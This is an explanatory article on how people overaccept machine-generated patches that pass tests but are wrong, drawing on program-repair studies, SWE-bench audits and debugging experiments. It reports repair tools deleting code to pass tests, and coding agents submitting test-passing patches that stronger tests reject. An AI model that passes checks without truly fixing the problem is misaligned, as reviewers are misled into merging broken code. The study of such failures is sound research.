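# Overacceptance of plausible but incorrect machine-generated patches

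## Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A patch is a proposed change to a program's source code, which programmers usually read as a list of lines removed and added. People once wrote nearly all patches, but software now writes many of them. Automated program repair (APR) generates patches for a known bug by search, from templates or, more recently, with a language model. A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits it, runs commands and submits changes by itself.

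Developers normally check a patch in two ways before adding it to a program. They run the test suite, a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In code review, another person reads the patch and approves it, asks for changes or rejects it. In many projects, developers submit the patch as a pull request (PR), and a maintainer, who has the authority to accept or refuse changes, adds it to the code by merging it.

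Even a test suite with thousands of cases checks only some of the inputs a program can receive, so a patch can produce the right output on every test and the wrong output on other inputs. A patch is *plausible* if it passes all the tests available when someone judges it. It is *correct* only if it also makes the program behave as intended on inputs that those tests don't cover. Here, "wrong patch" means a patch that is plausible but incorrect. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) call this overfitting, the usual term in program repair, because the patch fits the tests but not the intended behaviour.

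Overacceptance means that people approve wrong patches more often than the evidence about those patches warrants.

### An example: Rhino bug 76683

Rhino is Mozilla's JavaScript engine written in Java. A developer who signs as beard, in *RegExp regression (NullPointerException)*, reported that its regular-expression code was crashing inside a web server product. A regular expression is a pattern for searching text, and parentheses in the pattern mark the pieces of the match that the engine should keep. The crash came from this loop, at the line that the added comment points to:

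```java
for (int i = num; i < state.parenCount; i++) {
    // the next line is the one that crashes
    state.parens[i].length = 0;
}
state.parenCount = num;
```

The array `state.parens` holds the pieces of text that the engine has kept so far, and the loop sets the length of some of them to zero. Sometimes one of those entries is null, and Java throws an exception because there is no object whose length it can set.

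Two repair tools produced patches for this bug, and both patches pass all the test cases for it. Tao, Kim and colleagues, in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), print the two next to each other, as material for an experiment on how such patches affect people who are debugging. The worse one came from GenProg, an early tool that searches through random edits:

```diff
 for (int i = num; i < state.parenCount; i++) {
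-    state.parens[i].length = 0;
 }
```

The loop still counts from `num` to the end, and does nothing on the way. The crash is gone because the line that crashed is gone. The better patch adds a check:

```diff
 for (int i = num; i < state.parenCount; i++) {
-    state.parens[i].length = 0;
+    if (state != null && state.parens[i] != null) {
+        state.parens[i].length = 0;
+    }
 }
```

Half of that condition is unnecessary. A developer in the bug thread had already pointed out that `state` cannot be null, since the code uses it a few lines earlier. The other half correctly skips the null entries and resets the rest.

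Whether the missing line matters depends on the loop's purpose, which is documented in an older bug report. Walleij (2000), in *Rhino*, searched the text `<p>Some<br />test</p>` using a pattern with two alternatives, each with its own pair of parentheses. The engine tries the first alternative and provisionally captures `p>`, but the rest of that alternative does not match, so the engine moves on to the second, which matches and captures `p`. The first capture should then be blank, but Mozilla's engine returned the leftover `p>`. The developer who took the bug replied that the engine has to reset its captures after an alternative fails, and added the loop to do this.

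GenProg's patch therefore deletes an earlier bug fix. Nobody appears to have run Walleij's example against the emptied loop, but judging from the code, the leftover text should come back, so a web page that searched text this way would get a wrong answer and no error message. Mozilla added Walleij's case to its JavaScript test suite, and a repair tool required to pass that test would very probably have rejected this patch.

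Tao and colleagues used the original developers' fix as the standard and derived two requirements from it. The program must not crash on a null entry, and the loop must still process the array from `num` to the last entry. The empty loop meets only the first requirement, which is the only one checked by the tests that came with the bug.

### How often test-passing patches are wrong

Deletion of this kind was the normal output of early repair tools. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published patches of three tools for C programs, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Many of the patches were not even plausible, meaning that they gave wrong outputs on inputs in their own test suites. Only 110 of the 414 patches reported for GenProg gave the right outputs. Some of the test scripts were too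 weak to catch the errors. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which conventionally means "no error", and did not check the image. Qi and colleagues then examined the patches that did pass.

| Tool | Plausible patches | Correct | Wrong | Equivalent to one deletion or early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 5 | 95% | 104 |
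| RSRepair | 44 | 4 | 91% | 37 |
| AE | 27 | 3 | 89% | 22 |

Ye and colleagues give a range of 92% to 98% for the same three tools. Those percentages fit a different count, the share of bugs for which a tool produced no correct patch (22 of 24 for RSRepair and 103 of 105 for GenProg).

Patches that passed the tests could still do serious damage. One libtiff bug was a faulty check against integer overflow. The generated patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run their own code. Patches for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. In both cases the suite had a test for the faulty behaviour but none for the feature working correctly, so a patch could pass by removing the feature.

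To see how little passing the tests proved about a patch, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs, as many as AE and more than GenProg. Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg with tests that exposed its wrong patches. After two rounds, GenProg produced no patches.

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the tests and the search tools that now use them. A suite with thin coverage can serve human developers well enough, because they know roughly what the program is for and want it to work. A search tool has only the tests to describe what the program should do. Because it tries candidates until one passes, passing adds little independent evidence that the patch is right.

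Java repair tools produced similar results. Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, ran three tools on 224 bugs from well-tested Java libraries and got 84 plausible patches. They compared each patch by hand with the developers' fix, which took more than ten full working days, and marked it "unknown" if they had any doubt. They found 11 correct, 61 incorrect and 12 unknown, so between 73% and 87% of the patches were wrong, depending on the unknowns. Where a test suite left a feature untested, the tools removed code, as they had in C. Where the suite was stricter, they fitted the patch to the test data instead. For example, one change helps only with 2×2 matrices because the failing test used one.

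Hand labels of this sort contain errors too. Ye and colleagues found 10 overfitting patches that the researchers who built the tools had labeled correct. In another case, separate groups had variously labeled the same patch correct, overfitting and unknown.

For coding agents, the best base rate comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it was built. Each task pairs a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the pull request that resolved it. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix. Its patch must pass tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, as well as regression tests, which check that everything else still works. The agent never sees these tests, so it can't use them in a crude search for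 a passing edit, as GenProg did.

Some wrong patches still pass the tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents in the public ranking and ran them against strengthened tests, which include extra tests that the agent had not seen when it made the patch and that are meant to expose wrong patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted the released results for all 39 agents and found a rejection rate of 18.6%, or 2,682 of 14,446 patches.

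Yu and colleagues made the tests in two stages, mostly with a language model. In the first stage, the model wrote tests from the issue and the official fix, then more tests for lines near the fix that no test had run. In the second, it wrote deliberately faulty variants of the fix that still passed the tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The first batch of tests exposed a wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding the tests for lines that had not been run raised that only to 198, and adding the tests for faulty variants raised it to 251. So the existing tests mostly ran the relevant code but did not check its results closely enough.

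In one example from Django, a Python web framework, the task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, through an environment variable. Environment variables have to be strings, so the official fix converts the password with `str(passwd)`. Twenty-five agent patches assign `passwd` without converting it. They all pass the original test, because its password, `'secret'`, is already a string, but they fail a new test with a password that is not a string. This error is much harder to spot than an empty loop, since the wrong patch differs from the right one by a single function call. Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handle the main case and miss an edge case.

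The figures of around 90% and around 19% are not directly comparable because the bugs, languages and tools differ. Qi and colleagues also judged patches by close reading, while Yu and colleagues used tests, which can miss wrong patches. The agents' patches date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. However, OpenAI found that every leading model it tried could reproduce some of the official fixes or task details from memory. Agents would lack that advantage on new code, so the share of wrong patches in ordinary work could be higher.

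### Tests that are too strict

Tests can also make the opposite error and reject a correct patch, which inflates the count of wrong patches. This happens when a test checks a detail of the official fix that the issue doesn't require. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The official fix introduced a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails at the import, before any checks run.

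OpenAI's engineers audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models could not solve reliably, and found serious flaws in the tests or task description of 59.4% of them. They chose these tasks because they were hard, so the rate cannot be extrapolated to the other 362. Even if all of those were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) covers the whole benchmark, using two AI judges to read each task and its tests. Both judges flagged the tests as too strict in 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. After a language model loosened the flagged tests, 61% of the patches that had failed only the benchmark's own evaluation tests passed.

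OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The reasons include both tests that are too strict and tests that cover too little. Human reviewers chose low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

Strengthened tests also need scrutiny, because their makers derive them from the official fix. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them the new tests enforced peculiarities of that fix. They repaired those tests before calculating the 19.78% figure. Dropping the 53 tasks instead leaves 1,683 rejected patches, about 15% of the original 11,041. Some rejections remain debatable even after such repairs. In the Django password example, the issue as Yu and colleagues summarise it does not mention passwords that are not strings, and Shen and colleagues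 question many of the SWE-ABS labels on this ground. A patch can also behave differently from the official fix without being wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined passing patches that did behave differently and classified only 28.6% of them as certainly incorrect.

For agents on this benchmark, 15% to 20% is a reasonable estimate if "wrong" means failing a careful set of tests built around the official fix. The share that would let down the person who filed the issue is probably lower, but nobody has measured it well.

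### What review lets through

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of wrong patches that the reviewer approves. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct patches that the reviewer rejects. The share of accepted patches that are wrong also matters to a project, and it depends on *a*, *r* and what share of the patches that people and agents submit are wrong.

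Suppose that a share *w* of the submitted patches is wrong. The reviewer approves a fraction *a* of these, so wrong and accepted patches make up *wa* of everything submitted. Correct patches make up 1 − *w*, and the reviewer approves a fraction 1 − *r* of them, which adds (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*). The share of accepted patches that are wrong is the first amount divided by the sum of the two:

*wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*))

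Suppose *w* = 0.2, *a* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, values chosen for illustration rather than measured. Of 1,000 patches, 200 are wrong, and the reviewer approves 100 of them. The other 800 are correct, and the reviewer approves 720. The project therefore accepts 820 patches, of which 100, about 12%, are wrong. By catching half of the wrong patches, the reviewer has lowered their share from 20% to 12%, but has also rejected 80 correct patches.

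The same formula is easier to reason about as odds. Before review, the odds that a patch is wrong are *w* / (1 − *w*). Among accepted patches, those odds are multiplied by *a* / (1 − *r*), the rate at which the reviewer approves wrong patches divided by the rate at which the reviewer approves correct ones. Review therefore improves the quality of the accepted code only if the reviewer approves wrong patches less often than correct ones. If the two rates are equal, accepted patches are wrong as often as submitted ones. This happens with a reviewer who approves nearly everything, and also with one who rejects half of all patches without telling good from bad.

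This is also why a high merge rate does not by itself show overacceptance. The merge rate is the denominator of the fraction, *wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*), and it depends on both the quality of the submissions and the behaviour of the reviewers. In one invented project, 5% of submissions are wrong, and the reviewers approve 10% of the wrong patches and 95% of the correct ones. The project merges 91% of what it receives, and fewer than 1% of the merged patches are wrong. In a second invented project, 40% of submissions are wrong, and the reviewers approve 60% of the wrong patches and 70% of the correct ones. This project looks stricter because it merges only 66% of what it receives, but 36% of the merged patches are wrong.

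Approval statistics alone therefore can't establish overacceptance. Someone must also determine which patches were wrong, using a better method than the tests the reviewer had, and then measure how often reviewers approved those patches. The word "warrants" adds another condition, because a reviewer can judge only from what is available: the issue, the changed lines, the surrounding code and whatever the reviewer chooses to run. GenProg's patch for Rhino is a clear case, since the reviewer can see the deleted line and work out what it was for. If a defect appears only under a configuration that neither the issue nor the code hints at, approving the patch may have been a mistake only in hindsight. The stakes also matter, since an approval that would be reasonable for a throwaway script may be careless for code that checks passwords.

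One possible cause of overacceptance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. For example, a reviewer may see that all the tests passed and not ask what they covered. People can also approve a wrong patch because they are short of time, do not know the code, or face an error that is hard to see. An observer who sees only the approval cannot tell which cause was responsible. An experimenter can begin to separate these causes by giving comparable groups the same bug with a wrong patch, a correct patch, or no patch.

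## Debugging with good and bad patches: the experiments of 2014 to 2021

In 2014, Tao and colleagues asked 95 people to fix five real Java bugs, four from Rhino and one from Apache Commons Math, a library of mathematical functions. Each bug came with one of three aids: the name of the method that contains the bug, a machine-generated patch labeled "low-quality", or one labeled "high-quality". The control group got only the method's name, which made the comparison fair because any patch, good or bad, also shows where the bug is.

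Every participant had the bug report and the tests, including the one that failed because of the bug. The 44 graduate students worked in a supervised session of up to two hours. Tao and colleagues divided them into three groups with similar experience and gave each student the same kind of aid for all five bugs. Another 28 software engineers from 11 companies and 23 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used a website that rotated the aids, so one person could see all three kinds. The participants had little or no experience with the programs. The researchers warned them that the patches might not fix the bugs, told them that extra tests were being held back, and asked them to justify each submission.

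Participants could skip bugs, though the students rarely did. The students produced 216 usable patches out of a possible 220, and the online participants produced 121 out of a possible 255. A patch counted as correct if it passed the tests and met the requirements the researchers had drawn from the original developers' fix. Three people judged all 337 patches independently. They agreed on 283 at first and on 326 after clearing up misunderstandings about what some patches did, and they decided the other 11 by majority vote.

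| Aid | Patches submitted | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the buggy method | 109 | 52 (48%) | 17.3 minutes |
| High-quality patch | 116 | 82 (71%) | 14.7 minutes |
| Low-quality patch | 112 | 37 (33%) | 16.3 minutes |

The order was the same for students, engineers and Mechanical Turk workers, and for more and less experienced programmers.

Tao and colleagues used logistic regression to separate the effect of the aid from differences between people and bugs. The model estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of a correct submission when the other factors stay fixed. A high-quality patch multiplied the odds by 3.5 compared with the method's name, with a p-value that rounds to 0.00. A low-quality patch multiplied them by about 0.58, with p = 0.09, meaning that if bad patches made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time.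 Those figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.1 for the multiplier. Bad patches probably did harm, but the data are also consistent with no effect, and the paper's abstract reports the drop without that qualification.

The real uncertainty is probably larger still, because the regression treats the patches as independent although most people submitted several. Each student also had the same aid five times, so a few weak programmers in the low-quality group of 15 could have lowered many of the group's results.

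### Where the patches helped and where they hurt

The high-quality patch helped most with Rhino bug 192226, which the control group rated the hardest. The program crashes on a null reference, but the mistake is five lines before the crash, where the code lacks a condition. The patch adds it:

```diff
 String simpleCallName = null;
 if (type != TokenStream.NEW) {
-    simpleCallName = getSimpleCallName(node);
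+    if (!firstArgDone)
+        simpleCallName = getSimpleCallName(node);
```

About 70% of the submissions from people who had this patch were correct, while nobody who had the low-quality patch or the method's name fixed the bug. In a version of the regression with separate effects for each bug, the coefficient for this patch is 18.69, which would multiply the odds of a correct submission by more than 100 million. The percentages show a clear advantage, but the size of the coefficient is an artefact, because a logistic regression has no finite estimate when one of the groups it compares has no successes.

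On Rhino bug 217379, by contrast, the control group did better than both groups with patches, even though the high-quality patch is the same null check that most programmers would write. The program crashes because it calls `sub.toString()` when `sub` is null, and the fix is to check for null first, on that line. The control group rated this bug the easiest, and Tao and colleagues suggest that people didn't need the help.

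Most of the harm from bad patches also came from this easy bug. Its low-quality patch writes an unrelated number into the array that should hold the text. The patch's coefficient is −1.76, which means it divided the odds of success by nearly six, while the coefficients for the other four low-quality patches lie between −0.39 and 0.12. On the hardest bug, a bad patch could not lower the score because the control group scored zero. On Rhino bug 76683, people given the low-quality patch, which just empties the loop, did as well as the control group, perhaps because such a crude deletion made them suspicious. The overall drop from 48% to 33% is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a typical wrong patch does, since it depends heavily on one bug that people could fix without help.

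### What "high quality" meant

The experiment's main weakness is that its quality labels do not record whether a patch was correct. The labels come from an earlier survey in which 85 developers and computer science students ranked patches for the same bugs by how acceptable they found them. Each bug had two generated patches, and Tao and colleagues called the one with the better average rank high-quality and the other low-quality.

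Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, objected to that survey because none of the raters had worked on the programs. To judge a patch properly, they would have had to understand the bug report, trace what caused the failure, often by running the program, and think through the side effects of the change. Monperrus thought this was hardly possible on unfamiliar code in, say, half an hour per bug, and concluded that the raters had judged whether the code "looks good". Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, also object that the labels mix correctness with maintainability and other qualities.

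*Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the high-quality patch in Tao and colleagues' study was correct for only three of the five bugs. The Apache bug seems to be one of the other two. Its code throws an exception when `fa * fb >= 0.0`, but should do so only when the product is greater than zero. The high-quality patch changes the condition to `fa * fb > 0.0 || fa * fb >= 0.0`, which is true in exactly the same cases. As printed, the patch could not have made the failing test pass, so Tao and colleagues may have misprinted it.

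Each of the five low-quality patches breaks at least one requirement for a correct fix, so comparing people given a low-quality patch with people given the method's name does test the effect of wrong patches, though mostly crude ones. The 71% for high-quality patches combines correct and incorrect patches, and people given only correct ones might well have done better.

Acceptability is still a reasonable measure of a debugging aid. Monperrus distinguishes tools that repair a program without human involvement from tools that make recommendations to a developer. Patches from the first kind must work but need not be readable, while patches from the second must be understandable but may be incomplete. A developer who understands an incomplete patch can finish it. But a reviewer who must approve or reject a patch needs to know whether it is correct, so the most dangerous patches are wrong ones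 that look attractive.

### Whether people recognised the wrong patches

A participant who submits a wrong fix may have believed the patch was correct, or may have rejected it and then made a different mistake. Tao and colleagues' results do not separate these cases. In *Program Repair*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) asked participants whether they thought the patch was correct. Their 20 participants were all students from graduate-level classes, and ranged from people with little experience to former professional developers. They worked on eight bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real bugs in Java projects.

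The participants formed five groups of four. One group had no help, another had a ranked list of suspicious lines, and the other three each had the output of one repair tool (PraPR, SimFix or ACS). Depending on how well the tool had handled a bug, its output contained a correct patch, only wrong patches, or just a log of failed attempts.

Participants recognised 21 of 23 correct patches but only 5 of 21 wrong ones, a false rejection rate of about 9% and a false acceptance rate of about 76%. Acceptance by reviewers with these rates would multiply the odds that a patch is wrong by only about 0.83. If 20% of submitted patches were wrong, about 17% of accepted ones would be too.

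With only 21 judgments, the 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate is wide, from roughly 55% to 89%. Some of the patches were also hard to read. Ten of the 21 judgments involved PraPR, which writes its patches in bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, and supplied about five at a time. But SimFix supplies one patch at a time in ordinary source code, and participants recognised only one of its eight wrong patches as wrong.

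The fixes that people submitted followed the same pattern. With a correct patch, 28 of 31 submissions were correct (90%), compared with 16 of 23 (70%) with the list of suspicious lines, 11 of 15 (73%) with only a log, and 23% with wrong patches. The 23% probably overstates the harm of wrong patches, because Zhang and colleagues did not give every kind of patch for every bug. Seven combinations of a tool and a bug produced only wrong patches, and three of them involve one bug, Math-73. Only half of the unaided group fixed that bug, whereas all of them fixed Math-5, for which every tool had a correct patch. Some of the gap between 90% and 23% therefore comes from differences between the bugs. Even so, some people with the list of suspicious lines fixed Math-73, and nobody with the wrong patch from SimFix or ACS did.

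### The effect on time

A common claim is that wrong patches also slow people down. In *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid*, Liang, Ji and colleagues summarise the earlier experiments as showing that developers who have only incorrect patches succeed less often and take longer to debug.

The 2014 experiment does not support the claim that low-quality patches slow debugging. People given low-quality patches took 16.3 minutes on average, a minute less than the control group. In Tao and colleagues' regression on the logarithm of time, low-quality patches reduced debugging time by about 7% (p = 0.56), though the confidence interval allows for a slowdown of up to about 18%. The debugging aid explained only 1% of the variation in time, compared with 20% for the type of participant and 16% for the bug. High-quality patches reduced time by about 17%, which was also not statistically significant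 (p = 0.08), although Tao and colleagues conclude that people fixed bugs "more quickly" with them.

Zhang and colleagues measured the time spent judging a patch separately from total debugging time. People took 10.3 minutes to judge a wrong patch and 7.3 to judge a correct one. Yet their total debugging time was 17.0 minutes with wrong patches, 19.8 with correct ones and 21.8 with the list of suspicious lines. Perhaps people who accept a wrong patch stop looking for another fix, though the published averages can't confirm this. If so, wrong patches would mainly harm the quality of the fix, and a project that tracked only how fast its developers closed bugs would miss that harm.

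Both teams argue that people did not simply copy the patches, since copying would have taken seconds. The times suggest that people worked on the problem, but not that they checked the patches well. In 2024, Eladawy and colleagues did find that people debugged faster with correct suggestions than with wrong ones or none.

### Choosing among several patches

Repair tools often find several patches that pass the tests, and a developer then has to choose. Cambronero and colleagues studied this choice with 12 doctoral students at MIT and two bugs in C programs. One bug was in the image library libtiff and the other in PHP's `substr_compare` function, which compares parts of two strings. One group received five patches for each bug from Prophet, a repair tool that uses machine learning to estimate which candidates are likely to be correct. All five passed the tests and changed the same line, but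 only one was correct. The control group was told only which line was defective.

The group with patches submitted roughly as many correct fixes as the control group and took about as long to make a first submission. The patches could add less than in 2014 because this control group was given an exact line, which is a much better hint than the method name given to the 2014 control group.

With so few people, the experiment could have detected only a very large benefit. The group with patches made 12 submissions. If each group had made 12, a result of 8 correct against 4 would still not have been statistically significant. The nine hours of participants' screen recordings are more informative about why the patches did not help.

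Participants spent only 21% of the allotted time looking at the patches. They spent most of the rest reading and changing the original code, looking at tests and reading about the bug. Of the 12 submissions from the group with patches, seven were supplied patches submitted unchanged, one was a supplied patch with a single comparison altered, and four were the participants' own work. Few of the people who used a supplied patch picked the correct one. In five of the 12 cases, the participant picked a patch, saw it pass the tests, and neither changed it nor tried another. The researchers had told participants repeatedly that all five patches passed the tests, so seeing one pass gave no reason to prefer it.

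The PHP bug shows how difficult the choice was. The correct fix removes a branch that shortens the comparison. Prophet's correct patch does this in an odd way, by adding a condition that is never true. One of the wrong patches looks more sensible:

```c
// original condition
if (len > s1_len - offset) {

// correct patch: the branch never runs
if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !(1)) {

// wrong patch: the branch is skipped only if ht is 4
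if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !((ht == 4))) {
```

In PHP's source code at that time, `ht` was the number of arguments in the function call. The wrong patch therefore fixes calls with four arguments but not calls with five. To see this, a reviewer has to find out what `ht` means, and the recordings show one participant searching the file for it.

Participants spent only about 3% of the time allotted for each bug on the patches that switch off a branch completely. Suspicion of such patches would have been justified for GenProg, and was justified for the libtiff bug, where the patch that disabled the branch was wrong. But for the PHP bug, participants were neglecting the only correct patch.

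### Filtering patches with questions

Liang and colleagues thought that wrong patches could be useful if developers had a better way to sort through them. They pooled the published output of 13 repair tools for Defects4J. The pooled set had a correct patch for 76 bugs, compared with 34 for the best single tool, but it also contained a large number of wrong patches. Their program, InPaFer, helps a developer narrow the set with three types of yes-or-no questions: whether the fix belongs in a certain method, whether a certain line should run during the failing test, and whether a certain variable should have a certain value.

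In the bug Math41, for example, a function that computes the variance of part of an array has a loop that adds up the weights of the whole array. The correct patch changes the loop's limits. Two wrong patches instead change `length == 1`, an earlier condition for setting the variance of a single number to zero. One changes it to `length == 5`, so the failing test now meets the condition and passes. InPaFer prompts the developer to say whether the line that sets the variance to zero should run in this test. A developer who answers "no" eliminates both wrong patches without reading them.

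Even when every answer was right, in a simulation on 88 bugs, the questions removed all the wrong patches for only 42 bugs, some for 25 and none for 21. They can't separate two patches if InPaFer detects no difference between them during the failing test and they differ only on other inputs. Wrong patches of this kind are also the hardest for a reviewer to notice.

To test the program on people, Liang and colleagues divided 30 computer science students into three groups of ten (A, B and C). Each student tried to fix four bugs, with 30 minutes for each, using one method for two of the bugs and another method for the other two. The students did not know whether a set of patches included a correct one. The table shows how many of the ten students in a group fixed each bug, with the group in parentheses.

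| Bug | Correct patches in the set | No patches | Patches | Patches with InPaFer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart9 | 4 of 26 | 1 (A) | 9 (C) | 10 (B) |
| Math41 | 1 of 48 | 8 (B) | 6 (A) | 10 (C) |
| Lang14 | 0 of 8 | 5 (A) | 8 (C) | 10 (B) |
| Lang22 | 0 of 24 | 10 (B) | 5 (A) | 9 (C) |
| Total | | 24 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

Students who used InPaFer fixed 62.5% more bugs than students without patches and took 25.3% less time. On Lang14 and Lang22, where every patch was wrong, they fixed 19 out of 20, compared with 15 for students without patches and 13 for students who had the patches but not the questions. Liang and colleagues conclude that, with the right tool, a set of patches that are all wrong does no significant harm and may help.

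They attribute the difference between these two bugs to the content of the patches. The wrong patches for Lang14 contained part of the correct fix, and one student reported learning from them which method to call. The wrong patches for Lang22 were meaningless code. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that some wrong patches are useful hints to a person who is still looking for a fix, although it would still be a mistake to merge them.

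Differences between the groups could also explain some of these results. Group A had the lowest score on all four bugs, with or without patches. It was also the only group that never used InPaFer, so it missed the practice bug that the other two groups worked on first. If its members were weaker or less prepared, this would account for part of the apparent benefit of patches on Chart9 and Lang14, and part of the apparent harm on Math41 and Lang22. The strongest sign of harm in the experiment, the fall from 10 to 5 on Lang22, comes from comparing group B with group A.

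The advantage of InPaFer is also smaller when group A is excluded. On Math41 and Lang22, group B fixed 18 of 20 without patches and group C fixed 19 with InPaFer, although a baseline of 18 leaves little room for improvement. On Chart9 and Lang14, group C fixed 17 with plain patches and group B fixed 20 with InPaFer.

A second experiment avoids this problem because its two groups had similar overall scores. Liang and colleagues recruited 12 students and 8 professional developers and compared InPaFer with a ranked list of suspicious lines on the same four bugs. Participants fixed 37 out of 40 with InPaFer and 27 out of 40 with the list. Most of the difference came from Chart9, where the faulty line was 13th on the list. Nine out of 10 people fixed that bug with InPaFer, but only 2 out of 10 did with the list. More than half of the participants said they would give up on a list if its first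 three entries were wrong. On the two bugs with only wrong patches, people again fixed 19 out of 20 with InPaFer, compared with 17 with the list. Neither experiment included a group that answered similar questions without seeing any patches, so the benefit may have come from having to think about what the program should do.

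## Suggestions that pass every test without fixing the bug: the 2024 experiment

The experiments up to 2021 left the size of the harm uncertain. The 2014 experiment labeled patches by how acceptable they looked, and the later studies were small or compared groups that may have differed in ability. Eladawy and colleagues avoided both problems by using only patches that passed all of a project's tests, sorting them by whether they fixed the bug, and having every participant work under every condition.

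The 40 participants were graduate students and senior undergraduates from two software engineering courses. Their median programming experience was six years, but less than two in Java, and none had used automated program repair. Each participant tried to fix four bugs and had about 30 minutes for each. For one bug, they had only the code and the tests. For the other three, they also had a suggested patch: the fix written by the project's developers, a correct patch from a repair tool, or a wrong patch from a repair tool. The researchers randomised the choice of bugs, their order and their pairing with suggestions.

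Participants did not know who or what had written a suggestion, or whether it was correct. The researchers told them that a suggestion might not help, and that "passing all the tests does not necessarily mean that the bug is fixed".

The nine bugs came from Defects4J and the suggestions from three tools. TBar applies human-written repair templates, SimFix adapts similar code from the same project, and Recoder is a neural network trained on past fixes. The researchers chose only bugs for which these tools had produced both a correct and a wrong patch. They excluded bugs that seemed to take less than a minute or more than 30 minutes to fix, and bugs that required changes in several places.

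The nine bugs are small faults, such as a missing null check or a wrong comparison. One of them, Lang 51, is a missing `return` in Apache Commons Lang's *BooleanUtils.toBoolean()*, which converts text to true or false. The method has separate branches for words of different lengths, and without the `return`, the three-letter branch runs on into the four-letter one. The developer who reported the bug gave the example `"tru"`, which crashes the program when the method looks for a fourth letter. The correct fix returns false at the end of the three-letter branch. For two other bugs, the correct fix deletes code, so a participant who distrusted every deletion would have rejected a correct patch.

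The researchers judged participants' submissions by first looking for exact copies of the known correct and wrong patches. They then ran the project's tests on the rest, followed by a larger set of independent tests, and examined the last six by hand.

### What people submitted

| Suggestion | Sessions | Correct patch | Wrong patch | Patch that failed a project test | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
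| None | 40 | 15 (37.5%) | 6 (15%) | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong, machine-made | 40 | 8 (20%) | 27 (67.5%) | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, machine-made | 45 | 44 (97.8%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, developer-written | 44 | 39 (88.6%) | 4 (9.1%) | 0 | 1 |

The table has 169 sessions, although only 160 took place, because the researchers counted nine sessions twice. These sessions involved the bug Math 33, for which the correct machine-made patch was identical to the developers' fix, so they were counted under both headings. The paper's text gives totals of 44 for correct machine-made patches and 45 for developer-written ones, but the table correctly has them the other way round. Five of the nine sessions came from the developer-written condition and were added to the 40 machine-made ones, while the other four were machine-made sessions added to the developer-written total.

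People given a correct suggestion of either kind submitted a correct patch in 83 of 89 sessions (93.3%). With a wrong suggestion, 27 of 40 people submitted a wrong patch, compared with 6 of 40 who had no suggestion. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite an earlier experiment in which novice programmers also wrote wrong patches unaided.

Sessions with a suggestion produced 21 more wrong patches than sessions without one. They also produced 7 fewer correct patches and 2 fewer that failed a test, and 12 fewer of them ended with no patch. These are differences between totals, so they do not show what a particular participant would have done without the suggestion. But they indicate that about two thirds of the additional wrong patches replaced a failed patch or no patch, rather than a correct one. In a real project, such a bug would still have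 a failing test and an open report. A wrong patch makes the test pass, and the project may then close the report.

The effect is larger for a maintainer who sees only patches that pass the tests. Among those patches, 15 of 21 (71%) were correct when people had no suggestion, compared with 8 of 35 (23%) when they had a wrong one.

### Odds and probabilities

Eladawy and colleagues report that a correct machine-made suggestion increases debugging success by 14,000% and a wrong one decreases it by 65%. Both figures are changes in the odds of success (successes divided by failures), although the paper calls the second a fall in probability.

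Without a suggestion, there were 15 successes and 25 failures, so the odds of success were 0.6. With a correct machine-made suggestion, there were 44 successes and one failure, so the odds were 44, about 73 times as high. The published figure is larger because it comes from a logistic regression that also allows for differences between people and between bugs. The regression coefficient is 4.94, which gives an odds ratio of e^4.94, or about 140 (14,000%).

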